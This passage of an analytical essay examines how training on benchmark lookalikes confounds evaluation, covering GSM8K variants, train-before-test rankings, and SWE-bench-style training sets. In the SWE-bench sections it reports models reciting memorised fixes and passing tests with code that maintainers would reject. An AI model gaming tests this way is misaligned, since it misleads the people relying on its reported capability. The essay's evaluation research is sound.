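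Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores on the 50 tests were about 15 points apart, which is no more than chance would typically produce. A model with an independent 82% chance of solving each problem would typically show a range of about 17 points across 50 tests of this length.

In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who really understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the characters are called. They found that Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, sometimes failed on a renamed version of a problem it had solved in its original form. These failures are fair evidence that the model is unreliable, but they don't show that it had memorised the original, because a model that reasons unreliably would also fail occasionally.

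Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than on the average new version. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the models' results were independent, but all the models were tested on the same 100 problems. The new versions also have somewhat more three-digit answers, which could have made them slightly harder for all the models. In addition, several base models have exactly the same averages and spreads as their chat versions, which suggests that some entries in the results table are copying errors.

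These points don't affect the much larger falls on problems with extra clauses. Changing a problem's structure is also more informative about generator-targeted training than changing its numbers. A model that has learned to multiply pages, friends, visits and weeks can solve James's problem with any numbers, much as the solver of Diane's age problem in the first section could solve Emil's. But those steps no longer work if the problem adds that James's second friend stops replying in June. Adding clauses therefore lowers coverage, at least until developers train on problems with those clauses too.

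Mirzadeh and colleagues tried this kind of training on a small scale. They trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, generated from 50 templates that they kept separate from the test. The model's score rose slightly on other problems with one extra clause but fell on problems with two. They suggest on this basis that more training data will not improve reasoning, but results from one small model and 50 templates are too little evidence for that.

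### Unfamiliar or just harder?

Problems with two more clauses usually take more steps, so even a solver who had never practised on GSM8K would make more mistakes on them. As a rough estimate, if Phi-3.5-mini's 82.1% came from four-step problems and each step had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 95%, and the model would solve about 74% of six-step problems. It solved 44.8% of the problems with two more clauses.

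The remaining 29 points could mean that the model depended on familiar templates, but the added clauses may also be harder than the average step. In a problem about the cost of a phone call, for example, the clauses add a third price band and a discount that applies only if the bill is over $10. GSM1k has human solving rates, but Mirzadeh and colleagues report none for the altered problems, so it is unclear how much of the fall people would share.

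The irrelevant clauses add no necessary steps, so a longer calculation cannot explain the errors. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the distracting clause, considerably helped some weaker models but did not restore the scores of the stronger ones tested this way. But school problems rarely include a number that has no use, and a reader who knows this convention may look for a way to use it. In one NoOp problem, the solver has to compare the cost of loaves and muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Many people might subtract the donated items too.

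Developers can also train for this change. About a third of the *TinyGSM* problems already contain irrelevant information, because the dataset's makers asked for it. A model trained on them might do well on NoOp because it had practised ignoring such clauses, and an outsider couldn't tell that from the score. Once researchers publish a new kind of alteration, developers can imitate it.

### Learning from wrong answers

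Lookalike training sets include worked solutions, and developers usually discard those that end in a wrong answer. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) showed that these discarded solutions can still be useful.

They had a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 solve GSM8K's training problems many times, and collected one set of 594 traces with right answers and another of 594 with wrong answers. They trained smaller models on each set, and on 594 solutions written by people.

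| Model | Human solutions | Model traces, right answers | Model traces, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |

The gains are relative to training on the human solutions, so they do not show how much each model improved over its score before training. The 1- or 2-point differences between right and wrong traces are too small to mean much. The wrong traces also came from problems that the larger model had failed at least once, which were probably harder and may have been better training material.

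On other tasks, correct answers mattered more. In Countdown, where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, models trained on wrong traces scored 16% to 21%, while those trained on correct traces scored 34% to 38%. On MATH and a set of short programming tasks, wrong traces were again better training data than human solutions for Gemma 2 2B, but correct traces were better still.

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. First, solutions written by a related model are closer to what the smaller model would write, which makes them easier to learn from. When the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrased the human solutions to MATH problems, Gemma 2 2B's score after training rose from 17% to 20%, although the mathematics had not changed. Second, a trace with a wrong answer often contains mostly correct steps. Six of ten sampled traces with wrong answers had only minor errors, and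 four of a matching sample of ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed.

The team then tested traces that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma 2 2B scored 12% on MATH before any training, 8% after training on these traces alone, and 23% after training on traces with right answers. The models were therefore learning something about the mathematics in the traces, and did not benefit from the style alone.

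This suggests that models learn from a trace partly how to set out a solution, by breaking a story into quantities, taking them one at a time and stating a final number. Fewer than 600 examples were enough to create a difference of about 20 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and so few problems are unlikely to have taught it much new arithmetic. A rise in GSM8K scores may partly reflect a model learning to use abilities it already had. For a developer making lookalikes, a perfect verifier is also less important than it might seem, at least for problems this simple.

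### The tests in 2026

By late 2024, frontier models had little room left to improve on GSM8K and its variants, except for NoOp. That year, o1-preview scored 94.9% on the full GSM8K test, 94.0% on problems with two extra clauses, and 77.4% on NoOp. GSM1k's makers had promised to publish their problems by June 2025, expecting that grade-school maths would soon be too easy to distinguish between new models.

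These scores are a poor guide to current frontier models, which are far stronger. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, so the best models of 2026 are very unlikely to struggle with the problem about James's letters. Success in advanced mathematics does not directly test whether a model ignores an irrelevant clause, but o1-preview already did much better at this than the smaller models of its time. The same question about practice applies to the competition problems that have replaced GSM8K, since developers can study decades of past exam papers.

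Researchers still use GSM8K to test small experimental models, often after training them on TinyGSM, its best-known imitation. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) trains models on 11.7 million TinyGSM problems and then tests them on GSM8K. Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026), in *SwaFlow*, do much the same with language models that generate text by gradually removing noise. At every size, their pretrained models scored well above models trained on the same problems from random weights. The absolute scores are weak evidence of general mathematical ability, but the differences between models are easier to interpret because every model trained on the same lookalikes.

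## Ranking models after giving each the same training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) presents a general method for comparing models, which is to train them all on the same task data before testing them. When the method was applied to 56 open models, newer models lost almost all of their lead on MMLU and GSM8K over older models with equal training compute. The method works well for small open models, but it may not remove the effect of training on millions of imitation tasks.

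### Practice as a confounder

"Training on the test task" covers any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, including generator-targeted training. Qwen's developers mixed instructions with answers into pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing which mixtures did well on benchmarks. This can favour test-like text even if nobody writes practice questions.

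Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as cheating, since developers have good reason to train models on the kinds of task people will give them. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban the practice, and athletes came to see it as a good way to prepare.

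Training on the test task confounds comparisons between models because the amount varies from model to model and affects their scores. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much of this training a model has had, so the proposed remedy is to give every model plenty of it before comparing them.

### Older and newer models

They tested base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers split them at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. They then fitted the equation

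A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the accuracy from guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. Apart from any lead for newer models, accuracy stays at r until log C passes a threshold c, then rises steadily. The key number is θ, the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

Next, they trained every model on the same material and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, the material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 problems from MetaMath and a similar collection, Orca-Math.

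| Comparison at equal compute | Lead on MMLU (points) | Lead on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models over older ones, after equal practice | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| Older models with added practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups of older models, after equal practice | less than 1 | less than 1 |

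The last two rows are a check on the method. Giving some older models practice produced a lead much like that of the newer models, and the lead disappeared after further training for both groups. The result also held when the researchers chose the most favourable training settings for the newer models only.

Splitting the models by language gave a similar pattern. Models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than those trained mainly on English, and giving all the models the same training on the test task removed this gap too. This suggests the method is not specific to one cut-off date, although the two ways of splitting the models overlap.

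These results concern performance at equal compute, so newer models could still be better because their developers used more compute. The newest models in the study date from mid-2024, so the results do not cover the large gains from reasoning models since then.

### Knowing the answer and picking the letter

Giving older and newer models the same training on the test task could remove the newer models' lead for two reasons. Their earlier training might have taught the newer models only the format of the test, or it might have taught them a real skill that the older models then learned as well.

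The evidence favours format as the explanation for the newer models' lead on MMLU. In the usual version, the model sees four answers and chooses a letter. A "cloze" version measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, so the model never has to choose a letter. With this version, the newer models' lead fell to 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

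The researchers also did the reverse with two benchmarks that normally use cloze scoring: HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC Challenge, a set of school questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, newer models led by 11 and 12 points. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because it should have helped in both formats. At equal compute, the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice without knowing much more.

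There is no similar check for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 worked problems could teach an older model a good deal about arithmetic reasoning, as well as how to set out an answer. The GSM8K result is therefore good evidence that practice produced the newer models' lead, but it does not show that they had learned only narrow skills.

Newer models also led by about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of science questions, and on MuSR, the story-based reasoning problems. Organisers of a popular leaderboard had chosen both partly because leaks seemed unlikely, since access to GPQA was restricted and MuSR was new. Giving every model the same training on the test task still removed the leads, so restricted access and novelty had not prevented such training from affecting the scores.

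Giving models equal practice worked less well on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, where the lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. With the options cut to four, as in most of the practice questions, the lead fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. On the hardest problems in MATH, the lead barely changed, from 1.6 to 1.3 points. The method seems to need practice material fairly close to the test.

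### Emergence at smaller sizes

Some abilities appear to emerge suddenly as models grow. Small models score no better than guessing, and scores rise quickly above a certain size. On MMLU, the older models' scores began to rise at about 10²² training operations, roughly the amount used for Pythia 6.9B. After the models were trained on 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the amount used for the much smaller Pythia 410M. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%.

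All-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement, which was an earlier explanation of emergence. But MMLU scores still rose sharply when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a measure that gives credit for assigning more probability to the right answer. The rise was smoother with cloze scoring, which doesn't require models to choose a letter, so small models probably had some of the knowledge that MMLU tests before they could use it to choose one.

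On GSM8K, the threshold also fell more than tenfold after 320,000 practice problems. Here, the practice may have created the ability in smaller models rather than revealed it.

### Two models that change places

An invented example shows how equal practice can reverse a ranking. Models A and B would both score 10% on a benchmark without practice. With unlimited practice, A would reach 70% and B would reach 80%. Every 50,000 practice tasks halve the distance between a model's current score and its limit P, so after n tasks the score is

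P − (P − 10) × (1/2)^(n / 50,000).

A's developer has already used 150,000 practice tasks and B's has used 50,000. A tester then gives both models the same additional practice.

| Additional practice tasks for each model | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 45.0% |
| 50,000 | 66.3% | 62.5% |
| 100,000 | 68.1% | 71.3% |
| 200,000 | 69.5% | 77.8% |

Model A is the better choice for immediate use, and B for further training. The table also shows why the amount of practice matters. A still leads after 50,000 extra tasks because it has had more practice in total. The method assumes, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge, that practice has diminishing returns and that the tester provides enough of it.

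Giving real models the same training on the test task can also change their ranking. In one ranking of 61 models on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, Pythia-12B came about 23rd and Qwen1.5-14B about 50th. After the training, Qwen1.5-14B rose to about 14th and Pythia-12B fell to about 33rd.

### Agreement across 24 benchmarks

That ranking comes from *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), a follow-up by a different team from the GSM1k team. They trained each of the 61 models separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 trained models, and tested each one on the matching test set. If practice had been distorting the original rankings, the rankings from different benchmarks should agree more closely after every model has had this training.

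Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average τ between NQ-Open, previously an outlier, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

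Training might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, the team measured how well the original models predicted ordinary text published in 2025, after all the models were released. For base models, the ranking by this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training (average τ of 0.78), so the later rankings seem to reflect something already present in the models. The agreement was weaker for models that had already had instruction training (τ of 0.51).

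A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after equal training, up from 70% before. Within the Qwen family, it accounted for 93%. The factor closely tracks pretraining compute. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, thinks data quality, architecture and training methods also play a part, but leaves open exactly what the factor is.

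These results do not show that language models have only one ability, because the largest model in the study had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and almost any useful test would rank models that far apart in a similar order. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks that showed anomalies during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. This was sensible, but it may have removed cases in which the method works badly.

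### Separating size, ability and benchmark

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis, tries to separate these influences statistically, without retraining any models. It uses scores from 4,395 models on 19 groups of reasoning questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. Its "structured capabilities model" has two steps:

ability = w × log(model size) + a part that size does not explain

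score = a weighted sum of abilities + an error specific to the benchmark.

Larger models usually have greater abilities, but two models of the same size can differ. The weights show how much each benchmark depends on each ability. The error term captures anything that affects only one benchmark, such as confusing instructions. The thesis also adjusts the scores for guessing and for the S-shaped curve they tend to follow as models grow.

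In a simpler analysis without size or these adjustments, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. The thesis interprets this factor largely as a stand-in for size. In the full model, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Using the adjusted scores without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the adjustment, not the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

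The evidence that the full model works better is also weak. It did better on measures that reward a good fit with few parameters, but versions without size fitted the data better on others. Its average squared error in predicting scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

This approach could detect practice aimed at a single benchmark, because the benefit would appear in that benchmark's error term, but practice that helps on many benchmarks would look like an ability. Skill at choosing letters accounted for most of the newer models' lead on MMLU, and it could be part of any of the factors because all 19 groups of questions were multiple-choice.

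### Practising on the test questions without answers

Equal training requires suitable practice material, and the choice of material can greatly affect a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained the same small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

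Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that question teaches the model the format. The model then answers each benchmark question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority, without using the answer key. When the researchers trained models on half of the MATH questions and tested them on the other half, scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not simply adapted to the questions they trained on.

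When each model received the same training on the test task, the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another maths benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The researchers also compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. The reported lead of those versions, 27 points on average, almost disappeared after the same training. A version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a lead.

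Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the tasks. That is plausible for this base model, but the comparison has weaknesses. The original 27-point lead came from scores in other papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves. They also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models trained to reason at length. Reinforcement learning on maths questions may improve a base model's reasoning as well as its familiarity with the format.

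The method is faster than ordinary equal training. In one GSM8K test, it took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, while training on a large set of problems took 32 times as long. It does not suit programming tasks, where agreement between answers is a poor guide to correctness.

### Closed models and very large amounts of practice

Outsiders can give a closed model the same training only if its provider lets customers train it, which rules out many of the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers for this and hope the method will encourage them to make training easier. They also recommend that new benchmarks come with training data. But developers could use that data as a pattern for synthetic tasks, which may make equal training more necessary for those benchmarks.

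The researchers accept that scores after equal training measure a model's potential rather than its current behavior, and they recommend reporting both. The *train-before-test* page for LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that uses the method, compares choosing between models to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for a test and a stronger one who came underprepared. A customer who will use a model without further training may be better off with the one that resembles the student who crammed.

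The method is less certain to offset very heavy practice. It can offset a moderate amount, since the older models caught up on GSM8K after 600,000 problems. But suppose that in the invented example it takes a million tasks to halve the distance to a model's limit, and that A has already been trained on three million generated tasks and B on none. A starts at 62.5% and B at 10%. Training each on another 200,000 tasks would raise them only to about 63% and 19%, so A would keep its lead despite its lower limit.

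This could be a serious problem for ARC-AGI-2 if developers can generate millions of imitation puzzles, as the ARC Prize Foundation thinks. A tester could train every open model on NVARC's whole synthetic set, which has far fewer puzzles. The results would show how well the models solve ARC puzzles after extensive practice, but the benchmark is meant to measure how they handle puzzles they haven't been prepared for.

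## Software tasks: training environments built by the benchmark's own recipe

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. Its makers published their recipe for producing tasks, and other researchers have used it, or variations on it, to make thousands of training tasks. Training on these tasks raised small open models' scores on the benchmark's best-known version by 14 to 42 points. In the two best-documented cases, the training tasks came from different software projects than the test tasks, so memorised fixes are unlikely to explain the gains. It is less clear how much better the models became at programming in general.

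### A recipe for turning old fixes into tests

GitHub is a site that hosts software projects, each in a repository made up of the project's code and its history. Developers report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Someone then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* tasks in three stages. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Finally, they ran the tests with and without each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

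One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, Django's login code shouldn't query the database when there is no username, and the original fix makes the code stop early in that case. A model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds if the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it now pass, and the tests that already passed still do.

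The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers later reviewed 1,699 of them, and the company released the 500 clearest in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Most developers came to report their scores on this version.

People wrote each task in ARC-AGI and GSM8K, but SWE-bench generates its tasks mostly with scripts, which anyone can run on another repository. Jimenez and colleagues saw this as an advantage because new issues could keep the benchmark up to date. They also used the procedure to make training data, collecting 19,000 issues and fixes from 37 other repositories, though they did not require tests.

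### From repositories to training runs

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed SWE-bench's recipe closely in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They ran its extraction script on 358 repositories and got 64,689 candidate tasks. The hard part was making old code run, since each version needs the right supporting software. They set up that software for 11 repositories, none in SWE-bench, which took about 200 hours of human work. They then used SWE-bench's validation script to keep only the tasks whose fix made a failing test pass, which left 2,438.

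Next, they had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks as agents that could read files, edit code and run commands. They kept 491 traces (full records of an agent's actions and their results) in which the final code passed the tests. They trained Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate those traces.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, found a cheaper method. Four of them had also worked on SWE-bench. Instead of finding old bugs and rebuilding the software around them, they started with working software and broke it:

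1. An agent installs a project and runs its tests, and a person checks the result.
2. Programs and language models add bugs, for example by deleting a loop, rewriting a function or undoing an old pull request.
3. A script runs the tests and discards any bug that doesn't break at least one of them.
4. A language model writes an issue describing the problem.
5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tries to fix the bug, and the researchers keep its successful traces, up to three per task.

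This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, again excluding the 12 in SWE-bench. It cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours. Claude succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts, and the final training set had 5,016 traces.

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a more recent project, Scale-SWE, which again used real changes, this time on a larger scale. The table shows each project's main result on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task for the first two.

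| Training set | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| SWE-smith | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Scale-SWE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.0% | 64.0% |

### What the models learned

Training on fewer than 500 traces tripled the first model's score. That many traces are too few to teach it much new programming, and part of the gain came from learning to work as an agent. Before training, the model repeated the same action three times in a row in 29.4% of Verified tasks, and training on SWE-Gym made this less common.

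Training on SWE-smith's traces also affected how models approached bugs. A small model trained on tasks with ordinary issue texts tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of 500 test runs, compared with 127 for one trained on tasks whose issue text gave away a test. Reproducing a bug before fixing it is a good habit in any programming job, so this part of the gain may not be specific to SWE-bench.

If the gains were specific to the benchmark, training tasks that resembled it more closely should have worked better. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on about 500 traces from each kind of bug. Training on undone pull requests, which are most like SWE-bench tasks, gave a score of 9.2%, against 8.8% for rewritten functions and 8.6% for automatic edits. They attribute its lead to the resemblance, but each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points on 500 test tasks,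 so the order of these three could easily be chance. Bugs that a language model added on request did worse, at 5.7%.

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* compares models trained on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith with the same method. The SWE-smith model did slightly worse despite training on far more tasks, and the paper concludes that real data is inherently more effective than synthetic data. But SWE-Gym's tasks also came from SWE-bench's scripts, so they may have worked better because they were closer to the test. Testing both models on programming tasks from an unrelated source would help separate these explanations.

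Scores also rose steadily when Yang and colleagues kept the number of traces at 700 but drew them from 4, 25, 50 and then 100 repositories. In another experiment, they trained on 700 traces of bugs planted in a single repository, SymPy, a mathematics library that is part of SWE-bench. They used a version from before the test issues appeared. Their best model's score on 22 SymPy tasks rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, with a slight loss elsewhere. The gain was only two tasks, but it suggests that knowledge of a repository can help a model even if its training did not include the fixes it will need. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith could not have added such knowledge because they left out the benchmark's repositories, though Qwen may already have had some from its pretraining.

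### Fixes that models remember

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for two reasons, neither of which was generator-targeted training. The first was that many tasks were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for features that the issue didn't request.

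That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated 5% to 10%. A model without inside knowledge would therefore find it hard to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

The second reason was that models remembered the fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the issue did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that Django had added the setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for an issue about Django's login code when given a fragment of the issue. Gemini 3 Flash recited both the issue and the fix for a task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given some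 away, but a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

Jimenez and colleagues looked for a related problem in 2023 and found that most models did about as well on issues from that year as on older ones. But the models' scores were below 5%, so the comparison could have detected only a very large effect.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more systematic test. Experts split each issue in SWE-bench Verified into pieces, from vague to specific, and revealed them round by round to a model that could not see the code. The researchers recorded whether the model could name the files or functions involved, describe the logic of the fix, or reproduce the wording of the fix or its tests.

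Naming the right file is weak evidence of a memorised fix, because anyone who knows Django can guess where its login code is. Running the same test on equally popular repositories outside the benchmark would show how often models can locate a bug through general knowledge and careful reading. A higher success rate on the benchmark's 12 repositories would suggest memorised fixes or unusual familiarity with those repositories. It would not suggest generator-targeted training, because a model trained on SWE-Gym has practised the same kind of task without using any of Django's code.

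### Newer tests from similar recipes

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, a data company, released this harder test. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The same probing found fewer and milder signs of memorization on it, and no model could recite a complete fix.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro's public set still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Remembered fixes probably don't account for most of the rise, but heavy practice on similar tasks could. SWE-bench Pro uses different repositories and languages but keeps much of the recipe, because Scale AI also produced the tasks automatically from the history of code changes. SWE-rebench, another successor, automatically collects recent issues, which protects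 against memorised fixes but leaves coverage largely unchanged, as do the newly written GSM8K-style problems in GSM1k.

The second audit found SWE-bench Pro faulty as well. An agent-assisted review judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass, but in about a quarter of the benchmark the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

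If nobody could solve that quarter fairly, the highest fair score would be about 76%, so a model that scored 80.3% probably passed some of these tasks. It might have memorized the fixes or guessed the usual name for a function. It might also have learned from training what the tests in pull requests tend to check, which would be a skill specific to the recipe.

### What a decontamination check covers

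Researchers now make similar training tasks for other kinds of agent, and often check them for overlap with the tests. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe one such check in unusual detail in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*. They built 1,535 tasks for agents that work by typing commands, as in the benchmark Terminal-Bench. For each task, language models researched a professional problem and wrote the instructions, files, solution and verifier. Another agent then tried the task, and the system rebuilt it if too much of the work was already done in the supplied files.

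Training on 2,852 traces from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raised Qwen3.5-27B from 41.6% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. To check for contamination, the team compared the training tasks with 3,251 items from all the benchmarks they used. No pair shared a run of 13 words. The team then used several measures of similar wording to select 190 pairs for a language model to read in full, and it classified none as contaminated.

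This is good evidence that the training set contains no copies of test items, but weaker evidence that it contains no thorough rewordings, because the model read only those of the roughly 5 million possible pairs that shared some vocabulary.

The contamination check does not address training that targets the process used to generate the test tasks. A pair of tasks counted as contaminated if one was a copy or close paraphrase of the other, or the same problem with different names. Shared tools, subject knowledge and patterns of work did not count. That is a sensible definition of contamination, but a developer imitating a benchmark's recipe would reproduce those shared features. The training tasks follow Terminal-Bench's format, and the same harness ran the agents in training and in the test.

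Scores on other benchmarks show more about what the model learned. Zou and colleagues report that the model's success rate rose from 5.5% to 17.2% on AutomationBench, which covers office automation, and from 20.5% to 31.8% on VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery and travel. It also improved slightly on mathematics. The gains extended well beyond terminal tasks, but the model might have gained as much by imitating DeepSeek on long tasks of any kind. Training it on the same number of DeepSeek traces from unrelated work would show how much the terminal tasks contributed.

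The base model's history is a further complication. Qwen3.5-27B scored 41.6% before this training, while the best listed model built on the older Qwen3-32B scored 33.4% after training on synthetic terminal tasks. Another Qwen3-32B model, trained on 490,500 traces, scored 27.4%. The newer base model may be more capable, or its developers may already have trained it on many tasks of this kind.

### Testing each dataset on its own benchmark

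The link between training and test can be even closer. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that makes training data for models that use software tools. The pipeline runs a sequence of tool calls, such as finding a company, retrieving its accounts and calculating its growth. If the sequence works, a language model writes questions that the sequence would answer.

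They compared their data with Toucan, a dataset from another pipeline, by training a copy of Qwen3.5-4B on each. They then tested each copy on the benchmark from the pipeline that produced its training data. The score for choosing the right tools, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.086 with their data and 0.061 with Toucan. The share of questions that the model answered at all rose by 19.5 percentage points with their data and 23.0 with Toucan.

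Ouajdi and colleagues warn that these figures do not allow a controlled comparison of the two datasets. The figures are also weak evidence about tool use in general, because each model trained on tasks much like those in its test. Testing both models on both benchmarks would be an easy improvement. If each model gained only on the benchmark that resembled its training tasks, most of what it had learned would be specific to one pipeline.

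Such a gain can be limited even on familiar tasks. In their main experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on their data mainly learned to finish the task. It answered 86.0% of the test questions, up from 53.5%, but got only 8.3% of the required numbers right, up from 5.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Training for the job

A good reply to worries about training on SWE-bench's recipe is that the recipe samples real work. Epoch AI calls the benchmark's set-up realistic because models receive what a maintainer would see. A model that learns to fix bugs by practising on thousands of real ones has learned part of a programmer's job.

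The reply is strongest for work that resembles the tasks, but the recipe keeps only about one pull request in 40. It leaves out changes without tests and work that begins without a written issue. The average solution in the original benchmark changes 33 lines. A model could handle this kind of work well and still be poor at designing a new system or finding out what a customer wants.

Projects may also reject fixes that pass the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's repositories to review 296 fixes written by models from 2024 and 2025. Most of these fixes had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know which fixes came from AI. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing fixes. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers'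 own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had merged.

Some rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse in quality. The benchmark score didn't reflect this difference, which would matter to an employer.

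METR does not regard the rejections as proof of a basic limit on ability, because the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human developer would. The models are also much older than today's best. The study does not show that training on SWE-bench-like tasks caused the problems.

Training could produce a real gain even if maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass the tests. If they would accept half of the passing fixes from Qwen 2.5 Coder both before and after its SWE-smith training, its rate of acceptable fixes would rise from about 3% to 20%. The gain would be smaller if training had taught the model to pass tests with worse code, and larger if the model had also learned to write better code from Claude's traces.

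A review like METR's could settle this if maintainers compared fixes from the same model before and after training, without knowing which was which. Testing whether the gain extends to the rest of the job would also require tasks the recipe does not produce. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks for this purpose. If models trained on SWE-Gym or SWE-smith improved about as much on those as on SWE-bench, that would be strong evidence that the training had prepared them for the job. If most of the gain disappeared, the models had mainly learned to handle the kinds of change the recipe selects.

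## Puzzle generators as training material: what carries over to other tasks

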